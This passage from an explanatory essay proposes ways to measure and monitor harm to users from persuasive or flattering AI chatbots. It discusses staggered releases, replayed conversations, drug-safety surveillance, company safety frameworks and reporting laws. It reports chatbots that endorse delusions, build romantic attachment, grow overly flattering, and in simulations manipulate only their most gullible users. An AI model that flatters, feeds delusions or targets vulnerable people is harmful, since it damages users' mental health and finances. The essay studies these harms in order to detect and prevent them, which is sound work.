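A longer series of measurements helps. In Ontario, the share of schizophrenia cases associated with cannabis was higher after legalisation than before, but it had been rising for years and did not start rising faster. A researcher with only one measurement from before and one from after would have wrongly attributed the increase to legalisation.

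In a **staggered release**, the company gives the new model to a random half of its users and leaves the rest on the old one for a few months. Both groups see the same news and have the same rate of coincidental illness. False alarms affect both groups about equally, unless the detector makes different errors on the two models' writing.

False alarms still add noise, so the study would need more people. The earlier estimate of 235,000 people in each group to distinguish a rate of 2 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 assumed perfect detection. With a detector that catches 90% of real cases and correctly clears 99.9% of the rest, and one conversation from each person, each group would need about 2.2 million people. A university couldn't study groups that large, but each would be less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

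The company needs to choose at random who gets the new model first. If it lets eager customers switch early, the group with the new model will contain more heavy users from the start. Outside researchers can't be sure when a model changed. Kirgis and colleagues tested nominally the same OpenAI model two months apart and found that its behaviour had reversed.

**Amount of use.** If chatbots cause harm, people who use them more should generally be harmed more. Because illness can also cause heavy use, researchers would need to limit some people's hours at random, or replay conversations with different amounts of history. Moore and colleagues used replays and found that for every 100 extra messages of history, the share of replies that encouraged delusions rose by about four percentage points, even after accounting for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. This shows that longer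 conversations change the model's behaviour, but not how they affect the reader.

To find out whether AI has become more persuasive, researchers would compare the risk of harm from successive models at the same hours of use. If ten hours a week with the new model harms twice as many people as ten hours with the old one did, longer use can't explain the increase.

A study could match each user with a non-user of the same age, sex, income and medical history. This is the most direct way to account for illnesses that would have occurred without chatbots, but it gets harder as chatbots spread, because the few people who avoid them may be unusual in ways that affect their health. The comparison also measures only the effect of using chatbots versus not using them, so researchers would have to repeat it for each generation of models to see whether the effect had grown.

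Small studies can't closely match the people they compare. Among patients at Vanderbilt, 57% of those whose psychosis was worsened by a chatbot had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, compared with 82% of those who had used AI in neutral ways. The groups had 28 and 17 people, too few to tell whether the gap was real.

Moore and colleagues collected 589 conversation histories from 18 people and gave each model they tested the same messages up to a certain point. The model wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The users are the same in every test, so any difference in scores comes from the tested model or the grading.

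OpenAI's models did not improve steadily. Delusional behaviours appeared in 32.3% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, about half of those from the later GPT-4o, and 15.6% of those from GPT-5.4. Among Anthropic's models, romantic and similar relationship-building behaviours were about twice as common in the larger Opus 4.7 (27.0%) as in Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). Neither size nor release date reliably predicted how a model would behave, which is another reason not to infer a model's capability from the harm it causes.

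These tests could make almost any new model look safer, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, and some had gone badly partly by chance. Delusional behaviours appeared in 86.2% of the original chatbot replies, most of which GPT-4o had written. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same conversations again, the figure was 50.3%. A fair test therefore has to rerun the old model as well as the new one.

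The same problem affects companies' own tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built some of its tests from cases its existing models handled poorly. On one set of difficult mental health conversations, an October 2025 update raised GPT-5's score from 27% to 92%. The choice of cases may explain some of that gain, but probably not all of it, because the gain is so large.

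The amount of harm measured also depends on how testers access the model. Kirgis and colleagues had a simulated user hold 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the ordinary ChatGPT website and half through the API, the connection that software developers use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. Most researchers test only the API, which most users never see.

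Fixed conversations measure propensity rather than capability, because nobody is there to be persuaded. This makes them useful alongside a staggered release. Suppose harm is 50% higher among people who received the new model, but the new model encourages delusions no more often than the old one in fixed conversations. Greater capability is then a serious possibility, though the test may also have missed a new kind of flattery. To test capability directly, researchers could tell both models to argue for the same thing and randomly assign similar volunteers to talk to one or the other. If the new model changed more minds, it would be more persuasive, at least among the kind of people who volunteer.

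## What would a working early-warning system measure, and what exists now?

A working system would compare rates of harm under successive models and separately test whether those models had become more persuasive. As of late 2026, companies, regulators and volunteers each collect some of this information, but no public scheme combines it or sets in advance how large a rise in harm would lead to action. Medicine has dealt with similar problems for decades.

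### Sentinel surveillance

Sentinel surveillance means watching a few places or groups closely instead of watching everyone superficially. Health departments track flu this way by collecting case counts from the same clinics every week. Because the clinics count cases the same way each year, a change in the counts is more likely to reflect a change in the disease. For AI persuasion, the sentinel group would be the users thought to be most susceptible.

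A sentinel group that differs from the general population can give a misleading estimate, as happened with HIV in India. India estimated infections largely from blood tests at selected clinics, many of them in public hospitals. In 2006 the United Nations put the total at 5.7 million people. A household survey then tested about 100,000 people, and in 2007 the government and the UN cut the estimate to about 2.5 million. People at the clinics had been more likely to be infected than other Indians. This made the clinic data unreliable for estimating the size of the epidemic, but the data could still show whether it was growing, as long as the same kinds of people kept coming.

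### Drug-safety monitoring

Drug regulators collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a medicine has harmed someone. They rarely know how many people took the drug, so they often compare reports with other reports:

reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the problem ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

Suppose that 40 of 200 complaints about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 50 of 1,000 complaints about all the others. The ratio is 20% divided by 5%, or 4. One common rule calls for an investigation if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation. But a surge in billing complaints about that chatbot would lower the ratio without making anyone safer.

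The withdrawal of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, is one of the method's successes. In trials before its American launch in 1998, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 other infants. That difference could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition after vaccination.

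The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that, after about 1.5 million doses, 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by coincidence. Only 11 of the reported cases had begun that soon. But the CDC knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, and early results from other studies also suggested a risk. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later research put the risk at roughly one in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

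The painkiller Vioxx is the best-known failure. It went on sale in 1999, and many of the people who took it were at an age when heart attacks are unsurprising, so their doctors had little reason to report one. In a trial published in 2000, 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that the older drug protected the heart, and withdrew Vioxx only in 2004, after a trial against a placebo. Researchers led by David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

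Harm from chatbots is probably more like the Vioxx case than the RotaShield case. RotaShield's side effect was rare and usually appeared within days of a dose, whereas psychosis and financial ruin are fairly common and may follow months of conversation. The 2000 trial produced a warning about Vioxx four years before the drug's withdrawal, which shows that a warning is of limited use if nobody has agreed what to do about it.

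### What companies and volunteers count

The best-known published figures are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis each week. OpenAI chose the definitions, did the counting and decided what to release. Its 2026 update on mental health work describes tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and alerts to a person the user has nominated. The tests measure how a model replies, not what happens to its users. The update also mentions that a California court has brought several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding, which may eventually make more evidence public.

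A published count needs a baseline to be useful as a warning. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. That report will cover violence, not persuasion. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline. Without one, readers can't tell whether the figure reflects more violent users, more users overall or more careful checking.

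Anthropic's study of Claude conversations comes closer to what a warning system needs, because Sharma and colleagues applied the same definitions to a year of user feedback. This feedback covers only conversations that users chose to rate.

Outside the companies, the AI Incident Database collects incidents mainly from press reports, and the Human Line Project collects accounts from people affected and their families. Both can reveal kinds of harm nobody had thought to look for. But neither has figures on how many people used each chatbot, and both will receive more cases when the subject is in the news.

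### Company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies publish frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Persuasion's place in these frameworks is uncertain.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this threshold if it could systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect severe, large-scale harm. Google DeepMind also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to give early warning that a model may reach the main threshold before its next full assessment. The company calls the manipulation threshold exploratory.

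Google DeepMind's framework would give little weight to a small number of users whose lives were ruined. For biological weapons and some other dangers, it has a second, lower level for harm that is significant but not severe, but it has no such level for manipulation. If a model passes the main threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

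OpenAI once had a more direct measure. The first version of its Preparedness Framework (2023) graded models for persuasion from low to critical, and OpenAI said such grades would help it get ahead of escalating threats. A model would be graded critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had also said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, so a high grade for persuasion could have stopped a release.

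OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These may prevent some harm, but none of them ties a decision about release to a measured level of persuasiveness. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, beginning with biological and chemical capabilities, and appears to be the latest version published. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

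Manipulation has partly returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a separate document written to meet legal requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks it can handle manipulation better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand.

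This has some merit, since a short test can't reproduce months of use. But the document describes manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations and elections. Its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If 10,000 people each lost $200,000 after separate conversations, the total would be $2 billion, but it isn't clear that this would count as a single incident.

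The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in mid-2025 set thresholds for weapons and for AI that can do AI research. It left out persuasion because Anthropic thought the capability was not yet understood well enough.

### Reporting laws

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban applies only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban itself does not require anyone to count victims.

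Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, agree to assess harmful manipulation and to report serious incidents involving their models. They have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities, not to the public. A company has to connect the harm to its model before it has anything to report, which is difficult when the harm is an illness that many people develop anyway.

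California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the office must publish the data. The law does not require operators to report how many users they have, so 10,000 referrals among a million users would look the same as 10,000 among 100 million. The total could also rise because a chatbot had become better at noticing distress, and it would not include users whose delusions never led them to talk about suicide.

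| Scheme | What it counts | Who counts | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's crisis estimates | Users with possible signs of a crisis in a week | OpenAI | The public, when OpenAI chooses |
| Anthropic's study of Claude | Conversations that might distort beliefs, values or actions | Anthropic | The public, as summary figures |
| Case collections | Individual stories | Volunteers and non-profits | The public, in part |
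| Google DeepMind's threshold | A model's manipulative capability | Google DeepMind | The company, and governments in serious cases |
| OpenAI's governance framework | No fixed measure of manipulation | OpenAI | The company, and regulators where the law requires |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents linked to a model | Companies that signed | EU and national authorities |
| California's SB 243 | Referrals to crisis services | Companion-chatbot operators | A state office, then the public |

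### A usable design

Before releasing a new model, a company must first define what counts as a case, for example a user who comes to hold a clearly false belief with the chatbot's support and then acts on it at serious cost. The definition should leave out harmless reliance. Sharma and colleagues similarly say that someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars hasn't been disempowered. If the company improves its definition or its detector, it should run the old and new versions on the same conversations to keep the figures comparable.

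In the staggered release described earlier, the company then gives the new model to 12 million randomly chosen users and compares them for a month with 12 million who keep the old one. It also records hours of use and reports rates separately for heavy users and for groups thought to be more susceptible.

If the old model's group has one case per 10,000 users, it contains 1,200 cases. A detector as good as the hypothetical one described earlier, applied to each user's whole month, would catch about 1,080 of them and raise 12,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read every alert without knowing which model was involved. At ten minutes per alert, about 27 full-time reviewers could cover both groups in four weeks.

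Before the release, the company announces that it will act if the new model's group has at least 20% more confirmed cases. If the models were equally harmful, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one comparison in 10,000. A true rise of 30% would cross the threshold about 98% of the time. The company could then return everyone to the old model, tell the regulator, and find the cause before trying again. Someone whose pay does not depend on the release should make the decision. When GPT-4o became too flattering, some testers had doubts and many users were satisfied, but OpenAI had no rule for deciding which should prevail.

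A company that has to delay a release when it finds victims has a reason not to look hard for them. Outsiders therefore need to draw their own samples and check the company's counts. The FDA's Sentinel system, which Congress called for after the Vioxx affair, shows one way to do this. Insurers and hospitals keep their own records, run the FDA's programs on them and send back totals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a programme that lets four outside organisations evaluate the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring systems on site. They could also audit a count of harmed users if OpenAI included that in their task.

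Clinics could provide a check that doesn't depend on the companies. Based on the Vanderbilt records, services for people in their first psychotic episode seem a good place to start. If 50 of these clinics each saw 200 new patients a year, they could ask all 10,000 the same questions about chatbots. If chatbots had worsened the illness of 2% of them one year and 3% the next, the count would rise from 200 to 300, too large a change to be chance. The clinics would also have to ask each patient whether they used chatbots, since a rise in use from 40% to 60% would be enough to explain the increase.

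### Persuasion trials alongside the count

A count of victims can't show whether flattery or persuasive skill caused the harm, so the company would also run trials in which the old and new models argue for the same things. It would rerun the old model each time because people may become more trusting of AI, or more wary, from one year to the next.

Such trials need to be large. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a one-point difference between two models would take about 14,000 people per group. Measuring opinions beforehand could cut that to about 5,000, if opinions before and after were closely correlated. Some trials should last weeks, and they should measure what people do with real money as well as what they say they believe.

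Counting a model's manipulative cues before release would be cheaper, but Akbulut and colleagues found that the cues don't consistently predict whether people are persuaded.

The volunteers should include experts working in their own fields, partly because their mistakes can harm other people. Testing them would also show whether the AI's influence extends to people with the knowledge to resist it. For example, a bank could ask its loan officers to assess invented applications with an AI that secretly argues for the bad ones, and tell them afterwards what the AI was doing.

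The combinations of results would point to different problems.

| Harm among susceptible users | Harm among other users | Persuasion in trials | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | The model flatters or targets susceptible users | Correct its behaviour and help those affected |
| Up | Up | Flat | The model flatters everyone more, or people use it for longer | Restore the old model and compare hours of use |
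| Up | Up | Up | The model is more persuasive | Halt the release and warn other developers and governments |
| Flat | Flat | Up | Safeguards or good behaviour are hiding greater capability | Treat the trials as the warning |

The last row is the reason to run trials even when nobody seems to be getting hurt, because a criminal or a government could use a capable model without its safeguards.

### The privacy objection

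To compare susceptible users with everyone else, someone has to infer from private conversations who is lonely, manic, recently bereaved or short of money. A list of such people would be very valuable to fraudsters, and the company itself might be tempted to use it to sell subscriptions. The simulations in which a chatbot learned to manipulate only its most gullible users show that this kind of targeting needs little information.

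Even an honestly run system would intrude on many people's privacy. In the example above, reviewers would read the conversations of about 24,000 people who turned out not to be cases. Reading a random tenth of the alerts would reduce that to about 2,400. The comparison would still usually reveal a 50% rise in harm, but it would miss most rises of 20%. Software could instead group and summarise the conversations, as Anthropic did, but then nobody would read enough of the originals to know how often the software is wrong.

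Some precautions are easy to take. The company can calculate rates for groups without storing a label on anyone's account, keep the data away from advertising and sales staff, and delete it after the comparison. Studies that follow the same person for months, or connect conversations to medical records, should use volunteers. Volunteers will be less typical of users, but data from a few thousand could show whether the anonymous group rates are roughly right.

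Users may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could report them. OpenAI's police referrals concern threats of violence, but a frightened user may not know what the company reports. People with paranoid delusions are especially likely to react badly to being watched, and they are among the most important people for the system to count. A rule forbidding reviewers to pass on a case except to prevent serious, imminent harm would help if users believed it.

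### Is it wrong to wait for victims?

Miners used to carry canaries underground because the birds collapsed from carbon monoxide before people did. Treating vulnerable users this way would be indefensible if the developer could have prevented the harm. A developer that suspects its model feeds delusions should fix it, even though the fix will make the count of victims less informative.

The staged release in the example raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If the new model doubled the rate of harm, the staged release would harm about 1,200 extra people during the month. The usual alternative, releasing the model to all 1.2 billion users at once, would harm about 120,000 extra people in the same time. The staged release is much better, but it is acceptable only if the company has first run every test it can without putting users at risk, such as replaying old conversations and holding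 trials with volunteers.

The best reply to the objection is that harms to vulnerable users, such as psychosis or lost savings, deserve monitoring for those users' own sake. The monitoring would be justified without any theory about superhuman persuasion, and even if susceptible people turned out not to predict how everyone else responds. Regulators likewise monitor drugs to protect the patients who take them, whether or not a side effect in one group predicts anything about another.

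If the system is meant to protect the people it counts as well as warn everyone else, the company should help in each serious case at the time, and even a steady rate of harm is a reason to act. Recording cases and waiting for a trend would be enough only if the sole purpose were to warn others.

Helping people sooner will leave fewer cases of harm to count. The system can partly make up for this by also counting near misses, as airlines do. A near miss might be a conversation in which a safeguard stopped the model from endorsing a delusion, or a payment that a bank blocked after a customer said a chatbot had recommended it. These counts would still be affected by how well incidents are detected and how chatbot use changes, but they can be collected without anyone being seriously harmed.
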